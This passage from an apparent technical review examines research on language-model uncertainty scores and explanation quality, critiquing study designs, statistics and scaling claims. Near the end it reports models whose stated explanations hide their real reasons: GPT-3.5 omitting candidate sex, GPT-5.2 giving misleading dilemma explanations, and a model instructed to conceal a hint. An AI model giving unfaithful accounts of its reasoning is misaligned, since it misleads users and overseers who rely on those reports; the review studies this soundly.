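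| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized probability | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
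| NumSet | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

On average, all 16 uncertainty scores did best on questions with a single answer. Their ranking also changed, with Semantic Density falling from first on those questions to eleventh on questions with several valid answers. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the five scores that don't need token probabilities also did best on single-answer questions.

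A model looks less certain than it should when a question has several valid answers. If the model divides its probability evenly among $N$ equally good answers, each has a probability of $1/N$, and the uncertainty based on sequence probability is $\log_2 N$ bits, or 2 bits for four answers. Repeated samples also disagree with each other, which raises uncertainty scores based on agreement.

The scores fell on average, but the change differed between models. When questions had several valid answers, every score fell by at least 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B, but seven of the 16 scores improved slightly on Qwen2.5 14B and four did on Llama 3.1 8B. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may know only one of the valid answers and give it every time.

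Gaps in the lists of correct answers could also contribute. The students checked that each listed answer fitted the question but, as far as the instructions show, did not check that the list was complete. If a list of Australian cities omitted Hobart, the judging model would mark a confident and correct "Hobart" wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, which had the largest falls, were also the only models that scored lower on questions with several valid answers than on single-answer questions. GPT-4.1 got only 28 single-answer and 44 multi-answer questions wrong, so a few mistaken labels would matter. But the main finding doesn't depend on these labels alone, because even among answers marked correct, the scores showed more uncertainty when a question had several valid answers.

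Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so they appeared more certain than when they got an ordinary question wrong. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so at most 3.5 per cent of the time. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to give only the answer, in one short sentence.

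A masked review resembles an ambiguous question, since both lack the detail that would settle the answer. The uncertainty curves in the 2024 study could therefore be flat for a similar reason, with the classifier picking one reading of a text that no longer supports any. Matched questions can't fully replace noise, though, because they identify the source of the uncertainty but don't let researchers increase it in steps.

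### Two ways to mark an ambiguous question

Whether a model's uncertainty about an ambiguous question is too high or too low depends partly on which responses are marked correct. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be answered "dyslexia" or "anagram". They accept either answer, so high uncertainty is a false alarm. Goloburda and colleagues would accept only a request for clarification, so they would treat low uncertainty as overconfidence.

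Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. They then trained a separate error predictor for each kind of question and combined the predictors according to whether a question was ambiguous. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B without information about ambiguity, with the dataset's original or added ambiguity labels, and with a classifier's estimate of how likely the question was to be ambiguous. The last row uses a score based on mutual information between answers to repeated prompts.

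| Score and dataset | No ambiguity information | Dataset labels | Classifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

The estimates often helped more than the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier itself uses uncertainty scores as input, so its estimates may also include information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity. That would explain the last row, where the labels didn't help at all and the estimates nearly tripled the PRR. The gains from the labels are better evidence about ambiguity, but they are modest.

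There is a stronger, theoretical reason to keep ambiguity out of a test of epistemic uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report a proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on agreement between answers or between several models are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Noise that makes some texts ambiguous removes that guarantee, so researchers would have to test whether the scores still correlate with epistemic uncertainty.

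Tomov and colleagues also found that such scores did little better than chance on ambiguous questions. The result was milder on the matched questions in Goloburda and colleagues' tests, where the lowest average PRR was 0.26 and random rejection would score 0. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that entropy and agreement remained robust on questions with several answers, while stated confidence got much worse. The size of the problem therefore depends on the dataset and the score, but at least some scores became less reliable in all three studies.

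### Noise that people can still read

A better test would use only noise that people have confirmed doesn't change the answer. Readers would see the damaged text without the original, because "5up3rb" is much easier to read if you have just seen "superb". Researchers would keep a text only if readers still gave it the original label and agreed on it as often as they did for clean texts. This would exclude texts where a synonym reverses the meaning or a mask hides it.

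The work would be manageable for short texts. Applying seven kinds of noise to the 62 film reviews, at one noise level and in one order, would make 434 damaged versions, and three readers for each would give 1,302 readings. But so few reviews would give imprecise results, so the tweets would be a better choice for anyone who can recruit more readers.

Human checks would show that a text still has an answer, but not that more training would help the model find it. To test that, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on clean texts and another on texts with the same kind of noise, and compare them on new damaged texts. Marjanović and colleagues also suggest studying models trained on noisy text, but to see how the training affects the stability of explanations. If the copy trained on noisy texts is more accurate and less uncertain than the other, the uncertainty that training removed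 was epistemic. If it is less uncertain but no more accurate, the training only made it more confident.

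## Does high uncertainty mean a worse explanation?

If a classifier is unsure whether a film review is positive, a developer might also distrust the explanation of its answer. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose withholding the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. An attribution describes the trained model, and the model's behaviour may be largely accidental where it had little training data. When only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they would instead show a counterfactual, a similar case with a different label. Explaining a very uncertain prediction may also make it look more reliable than it is, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). That could happen even if the explanation were accurate.

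The rival view is that uncertainty and explanation quality are separate. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) point out in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* that uncertainty concerns a model's output at one point, while an explanation also depends on how the output changes around that point. Suppose we give three copies of a classifier the text "A superb, moving film", with $x_1 = 1$ for "superb" and $x_2 = 1$ for "moving".

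| Copy | Probability of "positive" | Output | Gradients for "superb", "moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5 + 0.40x_1 + 0.05x_2$ | 0.95 | 0.40, 0.05 |
| B | $0.5 + 0.05x_1 + 0.40x_2$ | 0.95 | 0.05, 0.40 |
| C | $0.1 + 0.40x_1 + 0.05x_2$ | 0.55 | 0.40, 0.05 |

A and B agree exactly on the answer, so comparing their outputs reveals no epistemic uncertainty, but their explanations are opposite. A and C have the same explanation but disagree about the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether such cases are common.

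### Correlations in the 2024 study

Marjanović and colleagues ranked texts by uncertainty and by plausibility (the average precision of the attribution against the human marks), then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A strongly negative value would mean the least certain answers had the least plausible explanations. Five models, four explanation methods and two uncertainty scores give 40 correlations for each dataset.

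| Dataset | Clean texts | Clean and noisy texts together | Only 90 and 95 per cent noise, wrong answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to just below 0 | −0.32 to 0.09 |
| SemEval | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| HateXplain | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

The expected link, in which less certain answers have less plausible explanations, appeared only on the film reviews and was mostly weak there. On the tweets and hate-speech posts, less certain answers had somewhat more plausible explanations. The researchers suggest that a model trained on noisy text, such as social media posts, learns to find the important words even when its answers are uncertain.

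The duplicated values for OPT make the results a poor basis for comparing methods, but the range for each dataset doesn't depend on which value belongs to which method.

### How much 62 reviews can show

With $n$ texts, a correlation differs from zero at the usual 5 per cent level only if its size exceeds

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n - 2 + t^2}}$$

where $t$ is about 2. For the 62 film reviews, this is $2/\sqrt{64} = 0.25$. The true threshold is slightly higher, because the researchers left out reviews that the model had misclassified. Only two of the 40 correlations on clean reviews pass it, −0.37 and −0.33, both for RoBERTa. Forty tests would produce about two such results on average even if no link existed. The clean reviews are therefore compatible with no link at all, though also with a moderate one.

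The other two datasets are large enough that chance can't explain their positive correlations, which only need to exceed about 0.05 for SemEval and 0.07 for HateXplain. But a correlation of 0.25 means the uncertainty ranking accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation in the plausibility ranking. At the highest correlation on HateXplain, it accounts for about a third.

### Other reasons for a positive link

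The training explanation is based on three datasets that differ in noise but also in topic, text length, difficulty and the number of marked words. Marjanović and colleagues did not train the same model with and without noise. They also suggest that the link on HateXplain could arise because some noise lowered both uncertainty and plausibility, but the link already appeared on clean posts.

On SemEval, the link between uncertainty and plausibility could come from the texts instead of the explanations. Even a random ranking of the words tends to get a higher plausibility score on a short text than on a long one. If classifiers are less sure about short tweets, those tweets will have high uncertainty and high plausibility even when the attributions are random. The results are consistent with this. For BERT, all eight correlations on clean tweets lie between 0.23 and 0.25, although the four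 methods work differently. On GPT-2 and OPT, SmoothGrad agreed poorly with the human marks from the start, yet its correlations with uncertainty are similar to those of the other methods. Correlating uncertainty with the plausibility of random scores would show how much of the link is unrelated to the explanations.

Counting only correctly classified texts could also create a positive link. Suppose a classifier is sure about 100 posts and unsure about another 100. In each group, half the explanations have an average precision of 0.9 and half have 0.5.

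| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 50 posts with good explanations | 50 | 45 |
| Right answers among the 50 posts with poor explanations | 50 | 25 |
| Average plausibility, all posts | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average plausibility, right answers only | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Uncertainty and plausibility are unrelated over all 200 posts. But a model with high uncertainty that misses the important words often misclassifies the post, so excluding misclassified posts removes many of the poor explanations from the high-uncertainty group. This bias would probably be largest on HateXplain, where the models misclassified about a third of the posts and the correlations were highest.

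When the researchers did include wrong answers, at 90 and 95 per cent noise, the correlation on HateXplain was close to zero for most models. They attribute the change to the loss of meaningful words, but they changed both the noise level and the selection of texts, so either could be the cause. Leaving out wrong answers also makes the result less useful in practice, because people most need a warning when the model is wrong.

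### Pooling the noisy copies

The 62 film reviews and their noisy copies provide up to 10,478 data points for each model. If these were independent, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, but copies of the same 62 reviews provide much less evidence than independent data points would.

With pooling, the noise level alone can also create a correlation. Suppose clean reviews average 0.3 bits of uncertainty and 0.8 plausibility, while reviews at 50 per cent noise average 0.7 bits and 0.6. Even if uncertainty and plausibility are unrelated at each level, the pooled correlation will be negative. This may have happened on SST-2, where 11 of the 40 correlations were positive on clean reviews and all 40 were negative after the researchers added the noisy copies. A developer usually has one version of a text and wants to know whether its explanation is poor, which the pooled correlation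 doesn't show.

Nor does the study directly test the rule about epistemic uncertainty, because its dropout score appears to be total entropy.

### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Brunet and colleagues did separate the epistemic part, using disagreement between models. For each of three datasets on credit and insurance risk, they trained 100 models that differed only in random seed, and collected the best 36 of 1,224 models from a wider search. They used Shapley values to explain the predictions for 1,000 people.

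Changing only the random seed changed the three most important factors, or the direction of one factor's effect, in 36 to 72 per cent of comparisons between models. For the wider set of models, the range was 60 to 84 per cent. Brunet and colleagues call this explanatory multiplicity.

Epistemic uncertainty was a useful warning of inconsistent explanations on only one of the three datasets. On that dataset, people with more uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent explanations, with correlations between uncertainty and agreement among the explanations ranging from −0.34 to −0.58. On the other two, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.23, so uncertainty was little help. A developer therefore can't assume that the warning will work on a new dataset.

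Madsen and colleagues raise the same problem for language models. Their training method keeps the baseline and the set of concepts used in explanations the same when training produces a different model. This makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare but doesn't guarantee that they will match.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) provide some direct evidence from text in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a model, changing only the seed. They then compared attributions from equally accurate copies on texts that those copies all labelled the same way. In one task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The copies' explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the importance on the name.

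Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words. A sentence now belonged to the second class if it did not contain "John", so it had no word that an attribution could highlight as the reason. On these sentences, the correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. The task was still easy to learn perfectly, so the models were probably confident, although the researchers did not measure their uncertainty. An explanation can evidently be unstable because word scores are the wrong way to express the reason for a classification, even if the text is easy for the model to classify.

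Their comparison of two realistic tasks fits the usual expectation better. Explanations were more stable for sorting scientific abstracts by field, where accuracy was 99.8 per cent, than for separating news from opinion, where it was about 96 per cent. But the texts in the two tasks also differed in length and language.

None of these disagreements proves that a particular explanation is bad. In the table of three copies, A and B have different attributions, but both are faithful. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two models work differently, since the explanation method could have caused the low agreement.

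### Evidence that uncertainty does help

The clearest support for the expected link comes from tables of measurements and photographs of leaves. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added noise to leaf images at seven levels, including zero. With each increase in noise, average uncertainty rose and the stability of explanations fell, giving a rank correlation of −1.0. However, any rising series has a rank correlation of −1 with any falling one. The result shows that noise affects both, but it does not show whether uncertainty identifies the individual images with unstable explanations.

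Another of their tests avoids this problem. They measured uncertainty on clean data about wine, beans and rice, sorted the samples by uncertainty into three equal groups, and added the same amount of noise to 50 samples from each group. Explanations were least stable in the most uncertain group on all three datasets and at all three noise levels. This is good evidence for the link, at least for the random forests and Shapley values they used.

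They also tested how much stability improves when a developer explains only the more certain half of the samples. They measured stability as the rank agreement between explanations before and after adding noise, where 1 means the same order.

| Data | Random forest, all samples | Random forest, certain half | Neural network, all samples | Neural network, certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
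| Beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

In the neural network test, which used LIME explanations and dropout uncertainty, selecting the more certain samples made stability slightly worse on the wine data. The random-forest gains may also be too high. That test mixed ten noise levels and measured uncertainty after adding the noise, so part of the gain could come from discarding the noisiest copies.

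Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations are also more faithful when the model is more certain, because removing the top-ranked features changed those predictions more. They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. A prediction of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, while one of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.4. The log-odds of the confident prediction can therefore drop much more before the prediction flips, whatever the quality of its explanation. Removing random features from the same samples would show how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

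### Confidence intervals for attributions

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of the attribution itself instead of inferring an explanation's quality from the output's uncertainty. One simple way is to train several models and record how much a feature's score varies across them. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) notes that researchers usually interpret this variance as uncertainty in the explanation, though under some conditions it also shows which features make the prediction uncertain.

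Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) show in *But Are You Sure?* how misleading this variation can be. They generated data from a known formula with three features, two of which were almost identical, and fitted 100 models. The range of explanations from these models contained the correct value only 51 per cent of the time, compared with a target of 95 per cent. When two features nearly always occur together, fitted models can consistently underrate the important one, so agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. "Superb" and "moving" could cause the same problem if they often appeared in the same reviews.

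Marx and colleagues propose intervals that account for other models that could have produced the data. A Bayesian version reached the 95 per cent target, but its intervals were almost four times as wide. It also needs a prior assumption about which models are likely, and its coverage fell to 75 per cent when the researchers deliberately made this assumption wrong.

For images of handwritten digits, the intervals shrank quickly with more training examples and were negligible at 10,000. This supports the idea that missing data makes explanations less certain. But Marx and colleagues want to explain the best possible model to learn about the world. Someone debugging a trained classifier needs to know what that classifier does, including its mistakes.

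### Uncertain answers and unfaithful reasoning

For models that write out their reasoning, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, report a link in the expected direction. They use a second model to identify the steps that logically support the final answer. Then they compare the answer's probabilities with the full reasoning, with only the supporting steps, and with no reasoning at all:

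$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

Here $D_1$ is the change from removing the other steps, and $D_2$ is the further change from removing the supporting steps too. A high score means the answer depends heavily on steps that don't appear to support it. Across five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and tests on maths and multi-step questions, the score correlated at 0.33 to 0.80 with the entropy of the answer.

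Part of this link may come from the measure itself, because uncertainty and unfaithfulness are both computed from the same output probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and removing the unsupported steps halves the odds of the chosen one. If its probability was 0.99 before the removal, $D_1$ is 0.004 bits. If it was 0.60, $D_1$ is 0.085 bits, about twenty times as much. The same change in odds therefore makes the explanation look much less faithful when the answer is uncertain.

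The link also depends on which part of the reasoning is measured. Unfaithfulness over the whole chain of reasoning had no clear link with the answer's uncertainty. The link between a step's unfaithfulness and its own uncertainty was weaker for steps further from the answer, and sometimes reversed. Unfaithfulness was also not consistently related to whether the answer was right. An uncertain answer may be a reason to check the last step, but it gives little information about the other steps.

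The measure does respond to some known hidden influences. When Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this, the answer's measured unfaithfulness rose on all three datasets. Comparing uncertainty with planted influences like this one would avoid calculating both correlated quantities from the same probabilities.

### Unstable attributions as a warning

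Marjanović and colleagues also propose using unstable attributions as a warning when a model is overconfident. They reason that instability may mean a text is close to the boundary between two answers.

Being close to the boundary is not enough to make an attribution unstable. If $p$ is the probability of "positive" and $z$ is its log-odds, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

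Moving towards the boundary changes the factor $p(1-p)$, but this factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the correlation the study uses to measure stability. The gradient's relative scores change only if the words' relative effects on the log-odds change. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, those effects are constant, and the relative scores are the same everywhere, even at the boundary.

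A large change in an attribution also doesn't always mean that the prediction is wrong. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) gives examples in which carefully chosen word substitutions greatly changed the attribution while the classifier stayed confident in the correct answer. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary typing errors would have the same effect. Some explanation methods also add randomness. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this from the model's randomness by changing either the model's seed or the explanation method's seed. The model generally caused more of the disagreement between explanations on two smaller datasets, while the explanation method caused more on two larger ones.

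*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes a more informative measure of stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations. If both change a lot, the model may be causing the instability. If only the explanation changes, the explanation method is a more likely cause.

Even then, the warning would have to outperform a simpler one. A developer who has already made noisy copies of a text can count how often the answer changes, without calculating any attributions. The extra calculation would be justified only if unstable attributions helped identify wrong answers that both this count and the original uncertainty score miss. Researchers could easily test this on labelled data.

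### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could build on the seed experiments by Loncour and colleagues by fine-tuning many copies of one model on clean text, and the same number on noisy versions of that text, using matching seeds. Disagreement between the copies would estimate epistemic uncertainty separately from the entropy they share. The researchers would then correlate uncertainty with explanation quality within each noise level, counting each text once.

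Researchers should include wrong answers in future studies and report them separately from right ones. To test plausibility, they would need random attributions as a control and new human marks on the noisy texts. To test faithfulness, they could plant words that decide the label, so that they know which words a good explanation should find. About 780 texts would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, whereas 62 texts give the same chance only for a correlation of 0.35.

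If the positive link appeared only in the copies trained on noisy text, that would support Marjanović and colleagues' explanation. If random attributions showed the same link, the texts would be its cause. If the link disappeared once wrong answers were included, it would have come from selecting only correct answers.

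## Do results on small models carry over to large ones?

Marjanović and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients for smaller language models and conclude that other gradient-based methods are more stable as models grow. Many models now in use are far larger than any in the 2024 study, so the second point matters more. But the models on which Integrated Gradients performed best differ from the others in more than size.

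### Size and reading direction

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have 110 to 125 million parameters, and their representation of each word draws on the whole sentence. GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M have about 350 million, and their representation of a word draws only on that word and the ones before it. Either the difference in size or the difference in context could explain why SmoothGrad overtook Integrated Gradients on the larger models.

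The fine-tuning also differed between these two groups of models. For the tweets and the hate-speech posts, the researchers trained GPT-2 and OPT with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a short warm-up and a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. They trained the other three models without weight decay or warm-up, and with a learning rate that fell in a straight line.

Reading direction is a plausible cause. A left-to-right classifier usually takes its answer from the last token, the only one whose representation covers the whole text. That could tie attributions to position, which would fit SmoothGrad's steady scores on GPT-2 and OPT even after half the words had changed. Tripling the size of a network seems less likely to have this effect.

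Researchers could separate the two with models that already exist.

| | Reads both ways | Reads left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 110 to 125 million parameters | BERT base, RoBERTa base, ELECTRA base (tested) | GPT-2 small, OPT-125M |
| 335 to 355 million parameters | BERT large, RoBERTa large, ELECTRA large | GPT-2 medium, OPT-350M (tested) |

If SmoothGrad also performs best on GPT-2 small, model size isn't needed to explain the result. If it performs best on BERT large, reading direction isn't needed to explain it. For these comparisons, the researchers would have to fine-tune all the models in the same way, with several random seeds each.

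Even the full table covers only a threefold range in size. A wider test needs one model family with many sizes, such as Qwen 3, whose dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) run from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models in a family usually share a design and similar training data, but developers sometimes train the smaller ones to imitate the larger ones, so size may not be the only difference in this comparison either.

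### A scaling law from two sizes

*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao and colleagues, October 2022) compared uncertainty across pre-trained models on a large scale, a month before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2026, Ou and colleagues reported from a comparison of 21 methods that larger models have lower uncertainty, and called this an empirical scaling law.

The claim rests on two sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and two of Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). Comparing sizes within a family avoids the main confound in the 2024 study, but two sizes are too few to establish a law. Scaling laws for language models usually take the form

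$$U(N) = a N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $U$ is the quantity of interest, here uncertainty. Two sizes determine $a$ and $b$ exactly, so the formula fits whatever the results are. If uncertainty fell from 0.60 at 1 billion parameters to 0.50 at 3 billion, this formula would predict 0.40 at 12 billion. A straight line through the same two points would predict 0.05. Only a third size could show which is closer.

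DeepSeek-V3 doesn't provide the third size, because it belongs to a different family.

### Lower uncertainty and more accurate uncertainty

Lower uncertainty in a larger model is an improvement only if accuracy rises to match. For example, a small model might be right 50 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 60 per cent, while a larger one is right 60 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 90 per cent. The larger model is less uncertain and more accurate, but it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the small model.

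Ou and colleagues' tables show whether the uncertainty estimates also became more accurate. These results are for trivia questions that the models answered directly, with the smaller model's figure first. Higher AUROC and lower calibration error (ECE) are better.

| Score | Qwen3 AUROC | Qwen3 ECE | Llama 3.2 AUROC | Llama 3.2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 67.6 → 84.7 | 52.4 → 21.7 | 61.8 → 59.7 | 29.0 → 51.8 |
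| Perplexity | 71.0 → 82.1 | 73.9 → 60.3 | 62.8 → 60.6 | 64.2 → 37.9 |
| P(True) | 65.0 → 85.8 | 50.7 → 53.5 | 52.3 → 48.7 | 38.6 → 21.0 |
| Verbalized probability | 57.7 → 73.1 | 63.1 → 20.1 | 60.4 → 51.8 | 57.3 → 43.6 |
| Deg | 69.9 → 75.7 | 50.3 → 37.8 | 81.4 → 83.6 | 21.5 → 19.0 |

All five uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones better on the larger Qwen3 model than on the smaller one. Only Deg did better on the larger Llama model, and by just two points. Uncertainty scores were therefore not consistently more useful on the larger model across the two families.

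The calibration error for sequence probability on Llama nearly doubled, evidently because the larger model answered more questions correctly while its sequence probabilities stayed near zero. The Brier scores are almost identical to the calibration errors, 29.0 for the smaller model and 51.8 for the larger. This happens when the confidence is close to zero for every answer, because both measures then equal the model's accuracy, which here rose from about three in ten to about half. A less accurate model therefore gets a lower calibration error when its confidence is near zero. On maths problems, where the smallest Llama model got nearly everything wrong, the error was only 3.6.

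The results for DeepSeek-V3 are more direct evidence against extrapolating from small models. Deg, one of the two best scores on the small models, had an AUROC of between 70 and 84 on trivia with those models, but 57 with DeepSeek-V3, not far above guessing. Its calibration error and Brier score were again close together (19 and 21), this time because nearly all the confidences were close to 1. DeepSeek-V3 probably gave the same answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so a score based on agreement could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On maths problems, BSDetector, which also uses the model's assessment of its own answer, had an AUROC of 81, compared with 68 for Deg.

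Ou and colleagues report that the methods did better on trivia and maths, on average, with DeepSeek-V3 than with the small models. But their average includes measures that rise with the model's accuracy, so part of the improvement comes from DeepSeek-V3's better answers.

### Why gradients stop being an option

To calculate a gradient, a computer runs the text through the network, keeps the intermediate results from every layer, and then passes a signal back through the layers. This takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary run and much more memory. Integrated Gradients repeats the calculation many times for each explanation. With 50 repeats, its share of the full 2024 grid would be about 120 million gradient calculations. On a model 1,000 times larger, each calculation would require roughly 1,000 times as much computation.

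Explaining models that write their answers takes more computation, because each token they write has its own probability and so its own attribution. Explaining every token of a 200-token answer with 50 repeats per token takes 10,000 gradient calculations.

Outsiders cannot compute gradients for a closed model, because the company's API returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but not the weights or word vectors that a gradient requires. They can still change the input and record how the output changes. They can also ask the model to explain its answer, but they then need to test whether the explanation is true.

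According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tests that check whether an explanation mentions a planted hint become less informative as models improve, because better models are misled by the hint less often. Tests that look for reasoning errors have the same problem. Methods for judging explanations, like the explanation methods themselves, may therefore fail to carry over to larger models.

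### Explanations that help predict the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if it describes how the model decides. This test doesn't depend on the model making mistakes.

They turned seven public datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. A model answers a question about one patient and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another real patient from the dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

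$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, so the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 10.3/28.8, or about 36 per cent.

The study covers 18 models, 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors. It also counts highly misleading explanations, meaning those that led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

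| Model | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.4% | 7.8% |

This study separates the effect of size from that of model family. Across six sizes of Qwen 3, the NSG rose with each increase in size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 17.5 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 36.5 per cent at 4 billion, the highest of all 18 models, and the two larger versions scored no higher. The closed models show no clear trend. Results from a model of about a billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to larger ones, but above a modest size that differs between families, further increases seem to matter little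 on these tasks. Reasoning for longer before answering didn't help much either.

GPT-5.2 gave one highly misleading explanation in a dilemma where a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again meant the men would die.

Some of these cases may be due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Based on the published ceilings on the NSG, even a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's usual answer to every question would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time, close to the model's misleading rate of 7.4 per cent. For Gemma 3 27B, such a predictor would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time, so chance can't account for most of that model's misleading explanations.

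A positive NSG also doesn't prove that a model knows its own reasons, because an explanation from any source might help a predictor by drawing attention to the relevant features. The researchers checked this by substituting explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore required no access to the model's own reasoning, perhaps because different models decide such cases in similar ways.

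Averages hide large differences between tasks. The NSG was 43 per cent on diabetes and 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse. The test also appears to work better for averages than for single explanations, since a similar measure scored near zero in the knowledge-editing tests.

### Changing one concept at a time

A prediction test reveals little about what an explanation left out. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the parts of a question that affect the answer with the parts that the explanation mentions. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 per cent of runs, and still preferred the woman in 70 per cent after the candidates' sexes were swapped. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

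Their method needs only the model's text output. GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The tested model answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the distribution of answers over $K$ rewrites:

$$\mathrm{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_k \,\|\, P\right)$$

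$P$ is the distribution for the original question and $P_k$ is the distribution for rewrite $k$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ more. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations present them as reasons. Matton and colleagues use a statistical model to pool information across questions because a correlation over three or four concepts is very unstable.

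In one example, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and one of them asks for help with measurements. The question is who is generally incompetent. Each cell gives a concept's effect, followed by how often the explanations cite it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
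| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

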